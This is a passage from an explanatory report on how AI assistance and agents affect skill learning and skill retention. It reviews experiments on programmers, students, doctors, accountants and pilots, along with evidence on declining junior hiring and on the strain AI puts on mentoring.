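A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what she meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If an agent wrote a statement that covered only exponents divisible by four, a case Fermat himself settled in the 17th century, Lean would still accept a correct proof of it. A mathematician could spot the restriction quickly, because the statement is short and uses only familiar arithmetic. For a theorem about newer concepts, she would also have to check the definitions behind it. And she would have to make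 sure the proof relies on no extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

Software engineers can use the same approach by describing precisely what a program must do and having agents prove that it does. This takes much of the work out of reviewing code but makes the description critical. For the web shop, an engineer might require that an account be locked after five consecutive failed logins. A program that permanently locks every account meets this requirement, so she must also state when customers must be able to log in.

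A proof could establish that a building's calculations follow from the stated loads, dimensions and material strengths. The engineer would still need a site investigation to check whether the soil has the strength used in the model, and an inspection to check whether the contractor built the connections as drawn.

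## Experiments on learning with and without AI help

Even when software does most of the checking, engineers have to know enough to question an agent's assumptions, and they have mostly learned that by doing the work. To find out whether AI help interferes with this learning, researchers have some people practise with an AI and others without one, then test everyone without it. In some of these experiments, the people who practised with AI did worse on the test, and in others they did better.

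### Performance and learning

Psychologists use *performance* for how well someone does a task while practising it, and *learning* for a change in ability that survives a delay and a change of conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies the distinction to AI by separating what people produce with help from the change in what they can do without it:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

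K₀ is a person's unassisted ability before a period of work, and K₁ is their unassisted ability afterwards, including on new problems and after a delay. A graduate who designs 20 beams with an agent may hand in 20 correct designs and still be no better at designing beams unaided, in which case ΔK (K₁ − K₀) is zero.

Practice that feels harder often teaches more, a pattern psychologists call *desirable difficulties*. Useful effort includes recalling something before looking it up, checking one's own answer and correcting one's own mistakes. If a graduate engineer's beam sags too far and she finds that she used the wrong stiffness, she will probably watch for that mistake next time. An agent that corrects the stiffness for her saves her an hour but takes away the practice. Some difficulties, such as a broken software licence, teach nothing useful.

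*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from an online mathematics platform to compare problems that AI can easily answer with problems it can't, before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, students remembered less about the AI-answerable problems in supervised tests, but their odds of answering those problems correctly in unsupervised tests rose by 85%, most likely because they were using AI. The records are observational, so they are weaker evidence of what caused the decline than an experiment would be.

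### Engineers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the experiment closest to engineering work. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly and had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and would write a complete solution on request. Everyone had the instructions and could search the web.

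Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards, without AI, they took a 14-question quiz on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the Trio library. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz because people can easily fix syntax errors with an AI query or a web search.

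The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. A rough calculation puts the true gap between 4 and 30 percentage points.

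The AI saved little time. People with AI took about 23 minutes on average and people without it took about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The AI helped people finish. Four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, while nobody with it did.

The largest gap was on debugging questions and the smallest on reading code. This makes sense, because both groups read code but those without AI had more to debug, with a median of three errors each compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for it, and the quiz covered the same ideas. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug by fixing errors like these. They had not planned the breakdown by question type, so it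 is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

If the pattern holds, engineers who direct AI could become reasonably good at following code but remain poor at working out why it fails, which would be a problem when they supervise the AI's work.

The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Even that much Python experience doesn't teach someone Trio, the library used in the experiment.

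In the first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Experiments without such checks may understate the difference AI makes, because some participants in the comparison group have also used AI.

### What the high scorers did differently

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had worked with the assistant:

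| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
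| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything, and they scored 26 points higher, so the obvious advice is to ask for explanations. Typing the AI's code by hand brought no noticeable benefit over pasting it.

But people chose how they worked with AI, so the scores don't prove that the manner of use caused the difference. The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%. If all of them would have scored 67% without AI, like the comparison group, then AI lowered the first 12 people's scores by 34 points and didn't lower the others' scores, and the advice is good. If instead the first 12 were weaker or less interested to begin with, they might have scored 50% without AI, and the others 84%. The average would still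 be 67%, but AI would have lowered both groups' scores by about the same amount, 17 points and 15 points. Asking for explanations would then be something that strong programmers do, and getting everyone else to do it might not help much.

The results for people who kept asking the AI to debug need the most caution. These people took longest and scored worst, but they may have asked for more help because they were already struggling. The groups are also very small, and the 86% figure comes from two people.

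An experiment with fraction problems suggests that this kind of self-selection happens. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant during practice, and 37 of them reported not using it. On the test afterwards, these 37 solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had an assistant. Both groups had practised on their own, so the AI is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap. People who turn down help are probably more able or more motivated, even though a short pretest had found no clear difference.

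### Losses on fractions, puzzles and student code

Liu and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The assistant had the answer to every practice problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

| | People analysed | Solved, after practice with AI | Solved, after practice without AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, without AI |
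|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment gives a better estimate for fractions than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but participants with AI could easily solve three because the AI supplied the answers. The researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they fixed this with a pretest taken without AI, and the gap between the groups fell from 17 points to six.

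Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget fractions, but the participants who used AI had missed some practice and may also have lost patience. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel like too much. The skipping fits that explanation, although the difference in the second experiment was small enough to be chance. Participants were also paid the same however well they did, so they had less reason to persist than an engineer whose building might fall down.

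Programming students who used ChatGPT scored higher on their code but lower on questions about the work. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had computer science undergraduates write three short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55 of them. The ChatGPT group scored 89% for their code, compared with 69% for the web search group. On questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored 41% immediately afterwards and 39% two days later, while the web search group scored 53% and 52%. Some questions were about details of the programs the students had submitted, so these scores partly measure memory of one piece of work rather than the ability to program.

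A teacher who saw only the code would have thought the ChatGPT group was ahead. Mentors in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with open-source projects, already find that work can look good when the newcomer doesn't understand it. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 mentors and administrators. One described choosing an applicant whose proposal "looked correct" and then discovering that the person didn't know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. The researchers didn't interview the newcomers, so they have only the mentors' view of what the newcomers understood.

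*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied how many points people lost for using AI help. The 124 participants put six objects in an order that satisfied a set of rules, first alone, then with or without an AI that revealed the right place for one object per click, and then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Between the first and last phases, people who had no AI sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those who lost 0.18 points per click and 1.32 for those who lost 0.1.

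A lack of practice would produce this order, but the evidence is weak. Even the difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups is significant only under a lenient statistical test, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. Wu and colleagues also found that people who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. This favours trying before asking, although here too people chose how long to try.

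### An experiment in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found by contrast that students allowed to use AI learned more. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A random half could use AI, and about two-thirds of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the others, who averaged 50%.

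The later gain is less certain than the earlier one, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. More of the students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the earlier gain roughly in half. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments in which students practised with AI tools and then took a test without them. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student in the middle of a class of 100 past seven or eight classmates. Losses are therefore not the usual result, but many of these tools were purpose-built tutors, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

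Contractor and Reyes gave people a chat assistant running the same model that Shen and Tamkin used, GPT-4o, so a better tool can't explain why the two studies got opposite results. The different incentives are a plausible explanation. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct test answer. Students also had to stay for most of the hour, so they gained little by finishing early.

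The tests also differed. The students took a test of knowledge, and asking ChatGPT how carbon capture works gave them the sort of facts it covered. Those with AI also spent a little less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which probably helped their scores. The Trio quiz tested whether engineers could repair code, a skill they don't practice when they receive finished code.

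Contractor and Reyes classed 9% of the AI users, roughly six students, as having the AI do the work for them. Their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but when they wrote on their own a week later, they had no advantage. This is weak evidence because the group was small and its members chose to delegate, though the result resembles the low scores of the engineers who did the same.

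Conditions in most engineering offices are closer to those in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Engineers have deadlines, and their clients pay for a working program or a safe design, whether or not anyone learned anything while producing it.

### Hints and answers

To find out whether the manner of use matters, researchers have to assign it at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. Others had no AI. Compared with that last group:

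| | Grades in practice, with AI | Grades in the exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

This 17% is relative to the other students' grades. In Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment, the AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, which is about 25% lower in relative terms.

The hints prevented most or all of the loss but didn't produce a gain. Students with the tutor more than doubled their practice grades, but KQED, an American public broadcaster, reports that they then only matched students who had practised alone. The practice grades alone would have suggested a much larger benefit. Fan points out that failing to detect a deficit doesn't prove there was none.

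Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly steered people towards a more active way of using the same AI:

| How the researchers steered people | Effect on later test scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Hints instead of solutions (Bastani and colleagues) | +0.18 |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Written guidance, first experiment | +0.22 |
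| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Written guidance, second experiment | No gain |
| A tutor that guided students step by step | No detectable difference from ChatGPT |

Learning improved in four of the six experiments, which is decent evidence that steering helps. It doesn't always work, because a tool doesn't determine how carefully students use it. Students given hints can click through them until the answer is obvious, and students given a complete answer by an ordinary chatbot can test every line of it. In the second experiment with written guidance, students pasted fewer questions into the AI but did no better in the exam.

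People can also learn from complete answers. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who practised without help. A worked solution is probably more useful to someone who would otherwise be stuck than to someone who could have found the answer in another five minutes.

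Beginners can also need more help than questions alone provide. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds of students revising their work were about three times as high with direct advice as with questions that only asked them to reflect. Combining the two worked best. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts, and most of the skills measured improved by nearly a standard deviation. An engineer could use an agent in the same way by writing the function or sizing the beam herself and then asking the agent to criticise her work.

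AI help can improve learning when teachers design it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), classes that used AI tools designed by their own instructors scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams that were mostly supervised and handwritten.

The design of the help therefore explains part of the disagreement between these experiments. It explains well why the two groups in the mathematics trial got different exam results with the same model. It doesn't explain why the engineers learned less and the undergraduates learned more with much the same chat assistant. Their goals seem to have mattered more. If a firm turns on a tool's learning mode, such as the one in Claude Code, but still judges junior engineers by how many tasks they close, they may turn it off again.

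### From chat assistants to agent teams

All of these experiments are better evidence about the effects of an hour of study than about those of a career. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately. The longest delay was in a trial that Fan cites, in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional means. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. Effects that build up over years appear only in long-run records, such as those of competitive programmers.

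Many of the studies are also small. Fan cites a review of 56 studies of learning with AI in which only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. Small studies often miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and the only working engineers in the studies described here were the 52 programmers in the Trio experiment.

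Nobody in these experiments directed a team of agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because people do less of the work when using them. Participants in their experiment could choose to hand over all the coding, whereas an agent normally does all of it by default. Their prediction is sensible, but an engineer who supervises agents may also get better at directing and reviewing work. An experiment would have to test those skills as well as her ability to debug a library she no longer uses directly.

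Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment is still the closest evidence for civil, structural and mechanical engineering, though the comparison is loose. In Luo and colleagues' beam-design system, when a beam fails a check, the language model picks a deeper section and tries again. A graduate who is shown only the final design doesn't see the beam that sagged too far, so she misses the kind of error that probably taught the unaided group in the Trio experiment to debug. The system could instead show her the failed beam and ask what she would change before the agent continues. To test whether this is worth the extra time, a firm could randomly assign half of its graduates to use this version, then a few months later ask all of them to find a misread span in a set of calculations without help.

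## Skill loss and hiring over months and years

Hour-long experiments can't show whether experienced engineers lose skills, or whether firms still train new engineers. The closest evidence on lost skills comes from doctors, accountants and pilots who worked with automation for months or years and then had to do without it.

### Doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years. The clinics used the software on some days and not on others. In the three months before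 the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In about three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it (145 of 648).

The doctors may not have become less skilled, because their workload also rose. The number of colonoscopies went from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits.

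The patients were also younger, with the median age falling from 62 to 59, and people under 60 had adenomas much less often (15%, compared with 36% of older patients). Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear drop. But they only split age into under 60 and 60 or older, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season could have contributed to the drop.

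Results from the days with AI make the drop harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, also below the earlier 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. In randomised trials, this kind of software raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. If the doctors' skills and their patients had stayed the same, detection with AI should have risen well above 28.4%. Either the software helped little at these clinics, or something lowered detection on all days, such as a heavier workload or a general decline in how carefully doctors searched.

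The drop was also uneven. Detection without AI fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. About two-thirds of the overall drop came from the five women, whose earlier rate was unusually high and might have fallen anyway. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, so they may mostly have missed smaller growths.

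A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
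|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' results were about the same after the AI period as before it. The experienced doctors' results are less certain than they look in the table. Given the size of the trial, their true rate after AI could have been anywhere from 23% to 31%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software and may never have relied on it much.

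Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the harm may disappear once people stop using the software, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. They think this shift is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

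An engineer could develop a similar habit. If a reviewer agent usually points out faults in the code, she may search less carefully when it isn't running. The comparison with doctors is loose, though, because a doctor searches live video, while an engineer can reread a change as often as she likes. Engineers who delegate whole tasks might also lose more skill than the doctors did, because the doctors still carried out the whole examination themselves.

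### Accountants whose software was withdrawn

People rarely have to give up automation that works, so lost skills are hard to observe. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, found an exception at a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, specialised software had done the accounting for the company's fixed assets (the long-lived things it owned), including calculating depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years the company uses it.

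In 2015 the company switched to a general accounting system that didn't calculate depreciation by default, so the accountants had to do it themselves, typically in a spreadsheet. They had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complex procedures, and they thought mistakes were likely. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026).

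Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish knowing what something is from knowing how to do it. An accountant may know what it means to write off an asset but not remember how to record the write-off. Likewise, a structural engineer could explain why a heavily loaded column might punch through a floor slab but not be able to calculate whether it will. She would sound competent in a meeting, and as long as the software worked, neither she nor her employer would have much reason to notice the gap.

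The study is weak evidence of how much skill people lose. It is based on 18 interviews with 16 people, some of whom worked for the software's maker. In the first 13 interviews, only three people brought up the old software, and only two of those worked directly on fixed assets. The study has no tests of the accountants' skills from before the software arrived, so the only baseline is what people remembered. The accountants also disliked the extra work, and some of their difficulties may have come from an awkward new system rather than from forgetting.

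Earlier studies disagree about whether business software erodes skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues review some that found auditors who relied on decision software knew less, and another that found no such effect from company-wide business systems. One study found that employees knew less about the task but more about the software. The same may happen to engineers who work with agents. Knowing how to brief an agent on a foundation design makes an engineer more productive, but it won't help her much if the agent gets the foundation wrong.

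Agents do a much wider range of work than the accountants' software did, so an engineer could lose more skills, though directing and judging their work might help her retain some knowledge. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later case study by Rinta-Kahila's group, describes accountants who lost expertise in tasks for which they remained accountable. A structural engineer who seals an agent's design is also accountable for it.

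### Which flying skills pilots kept

Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

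Evidence on hand-flying itself is mixed. In their reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 aviation study as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

For a programmer, writing a loop or using a debugger might be the equivalent of hand-flying, and knowing how the parts of a system fit together might be the equivalent of tracking the aircraft's position. If the pattern in Casner and colleagues' study carries over, a programmer who returns to coding after a year of directing agents could still write a correct function quickly but not know which other services would break if she changed a database table. Her fluency might convince her that she had lost nothing. A firm that tested her with a short coding exercise would make the same mistake, and would learn more by asking her to trace a fault through the system she is responsible for.

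Airline pilots may keep their skills better than engineers do, because they have to pass regular simulator checks and few engineers face similar tests. Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only after years of automated flying, so they don't know how well the same pilots would have done before. The link with mind-wandering may not be causal, because pilots who were weaker at navigation might also have been less interested in following it.

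Some people keep what they learn from AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites two studies that found this. In a call centre, employees who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment, patent lawyers did better work with AI. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or poorly. Apparently, some juniors had learned from the AI, while others had relied on it instead of learning.

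### Ten thousand programmers over eight years

Yao's own study looks for the same split among programmers. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where people practise on programming puzzles and compete in timed contests. As in chess, each user has a rating that rises or falls with contest results.

Codeforces doesn't record whether someone used AI, so Yao infers it from the practice records. A person working alone typically submits a solution, learns that it fails, finds the bug and tries again. Someone who submits an AI's code is more likely to succeed the first time, but if the code fails, they may not understand it well enough to fix it quickly. Yao therefore combines three measures into a score that rises when a user solves more problems on the first attempt, takes fewer attempts per solved problem, and retries less often within 30 minutes of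 a failure.

Programming skill doesn't explain the pattern, because before AI tools were available, higher-rated users tended to have slightly lower scores.

It is less certain that AI does. The newest users' scores rose relative to those of users who joined before 2019, but the groups were already following different trends before ChatGPT came out. At the same stage of their careers, people who joined after GitHub launched Copilot in June 2021 scored about the same as those who joined in the two or so years before. The newest users also differed most from the oldest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to succeed at the first attempt, and did not differ on the easiest. A gradual change in how people practise, unrelated to AI, could have produced much of this pattern. The score is therefore a possible but noisy sign of AI use.

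Yao then compared the scores with how much users' ratings rose after ChatGPT's release. Some users also appeared in the finals of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics, which ban AI. The table gives the change in rating gain that went with each extra unit of the score:

| First rated contest | Not linked to the elite competitions | Linked to the elite competitions |
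|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −3.8 | −2.7 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −10.7 | −0.2 |
| July 2021 to 2024 | −23.1 | +13.7 |

Among ordinary users, a high score went with slower improvement, especially for those who had learned with AI tools around. The overall effect is small. A score one standard deviation higher went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. Their ratings still rose, so this would be skill they didn't gain rather than skill they lost. None of the figures for elite competitors is clearly different from zero, and the last comes from only 260 people.

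Within the ICPC, the pattern was the reverse. Yao measured how far each competitor's practice had shifted towards the high-score pattern before the contest. Among competitors who had started in the AI era, larger shifts were associated with better team results. For each standard deviation of shift, the associated change in problems solved was about 0.16 higher than among competitors who had started before 2019. These teams solved 4.8 problems on average. This is weak evidence that AI-style practice helps, because only 67 competitors had started in the AI era and each result belonged to a team of three.

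Yao attributes the difference between the groups to how people use AI. Suppose two users both solve 80% of practice problems on the first attempt. One has the AI write the code. The other works out the solution herself and asks the AI to check it for mistakes before she submits it. Only the second is building skill. Qualifying rounds without AI will probably eliminate the first user and let the second through. A high score therefore mostly reflects the second way of working among elite competitors, and a mixture of the two among everyone else.

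Yao calls the difference between the groups suggestive, and other explanations are possible. Elite competitors often train with coaches and teammates, which could protect them from the effects of poor practice. They also left the site's practice area more often than other users, so the comparison depends on who stayed. When Yao loosened the rule for how active a user had to be, a high score was associated with slower improvement among elite competitors too. The ratings come from unsupervised online contests, where some people may have used AI.

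A manager at a software firm can't tell from a clean record of merged changes which kind of programmer she has. An occasional task without AI would help her find out. But Codeforces ratings are based on short puzzles with definite answers, so they don't measure how well an engineer understands a large system or works out what a client needs, which is much of an engineer's skill.

Practice with a machine can also build skill. Yao cites chess research in which training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer takes the opponent's place, so players still have to find their own moves.

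### Whether firms still hire juniors

Junior engineers need to be hired before they can learn on the job, and Fan cites two US studies as early evidence that junior hiring has fallen at firms that adopt AI.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analyzed records from ADP, a large payroll company. They found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment had fallen by 13% in relative terms among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

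If a firm goes from 100 junior programmers to 80, the absolute decline is 20%. But if its juniors in jobs that AI barely affects fall from 100 to 93 over the same period, 7% of the programmers would probably have gone anyway. The decline relative to those other juniors is 14% (1 − 80/93). This relative figure is better evidence about AI's effect because it removes whatever affected all the firm's juniors equally.

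In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used CVs and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as adopting AI if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopting firms fell compared with other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

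AI is not the only possible cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by comparing jobs within the same firm, since a rise in interest rates affects the whole firm. They found the same pattern when they left out technology companies.

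These checks make interest rates and over-hiring less likely to be the full explanation, but don't rule them out. A graduate costs a firm money now and brings most of the benefit later, so high interest rates may reduce junior hiring more than senior hiring, and a comparison within the firm would not remove that difference. In the second study, the firms that advertised for AI specialists may also have been those that hired too many juniors in 2021.

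The timing is another reason for caution. Junior employment began to fall only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when the tools could do much less of a junior's work than agents can now. Employers may have cut back because they expected the tools to improve, but interest rates had also risen shortly before. If junior hiring in exposed jobs stays low after borrowing becomes cheap again and firms no longer have surplus staff, AI will be the more convincing explanation.

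Hiring figures are also a poor measure of how much training people get. A firm that hires half as many graduates might train each of them more, or it might give each of them the same agents and no training.

### Why firms might train too few juniors

According to Fan, economists including Ide, Garicano and Rayo, and Afrouzi and colleagues have modelled what happens when AI takes over the entry-level tasks through which juniors pick up know-how that is hard to write down. The reasoning can be followed with invented figures for a firm that takes three years to train an engineer:

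| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Her pay and the seniors' time spent on her, per year | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Value to the firm of her routine work, per year | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Net cost over three years | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Firm's expected gain after training | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Before agents, the junior's routine work, such as fixing small bugs or checking standard beams, nearly pays for her training. Once trained, she is worth $20,000 a year more to the firm than it pays her. She is equally likely to leave straight away or stay four more years, so the firm can expect to gain $40,000 (half of 4 × $20,000). This is more than the $30,000 it spends, so it hires her.

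Then an agent becomes able to do the same routine work for $20,000 a year. The junior works as well as ever, but her routine work is now worth only $20,000 a year to the firm. Training her costs $150,000, and the firm still expects to get back $40,000, so it stops hiring juniors.

The training might still be worth far more than $150,000 in total, because the junior engineer would earn a higher salary for decades and her later employers would benefit too. But the firm that pays for the training gets only part of that value. She could in theory make up the difference by accepting about $37,000 a year less, but few graduates could live on the remaining salary, and banks seldom lend against future engineering salaries. The firm could ask her to promise to stay, but such promises are hard to enforce.

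Every firm has a reason to let other firms train juniors and then hire them once they are senior. If most firms do this, seniors become scarce some years later and their pay rises. That would eventually make training attractive again, but a firm that starts then has to wait years for its first new senior.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. If agents helped the junior learn the job in eight months instead of three years, training her would cost only about $33,000 and the firm would again hire her. Her work would also be worth more than $20,000 if she used agents to do more valuable work than they could do alone. Agents may improve enough that firms need far fewer senior engineers, and then it would make sense to train fewer juniors. The argument is strongest if agents soon take over juniors' work but still need an experienced person to judge what they produce.

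### Mentors who check instead of teach

AI can also add to the work senior engineers do to train juniors. In their October 2026 study of Google Summer of Code, Xing and colleagues also examined how AI affected the mentors. Besides the interviews, they analysed 15 discussions on the programme's private mailing list, with 194 replies from people at 25 organisations.

Mentors used to learn what a newcomer understood by reading her code, but now they first have to find out whether she has checked it. One mentor was sent a 5,000-line change and was expected to review it within two days. Others spent time reminding people of the rules on AI, or debating whether to fail a newcomer who had broken them. One organisation left the programme because it could no longer handle the work.

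Newcomers may also get less out of mentoring. One mentor described debugging with a contributor as hard work that they both learned from. With AI, a newcomer can skip that work. One newcomer told a mentor, "I won't be able to create more PRs until my AI limit renews". Some past participants return as mentors, so the programme could run short of mentors if newcomers learn too little to take over or if current mentors burn out.

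AI saved mentors time in some ways. One mentor used it to prepare introductory material and answer newcomers' questions, and another said that AI-written summaries made the workload manageable. Automatic first reviews gave newcomers quick feedback, but one mentor found that they caught syntax errors and missed code that didn't do what it was meant to do.

The extra work depends partly on the organisation's rules. If it bans AI-written code, mentors have to work out who wrote what, which one mentor called "next to impossible". Requiring people to disclose AI use can also add work. One mentor estimated that reviews took 20% to 30% longer after a disclosure. Other organisations allow AI but expect newcomers to explain their work. A mentor can check this by asking "Why did you choose to do it this way", and the conversation that follows also teaches the newcomer. An engineering firm could do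 the same with a graduate's beam calculation by asking why she chose that support condition and what would change if the beam were continuous.

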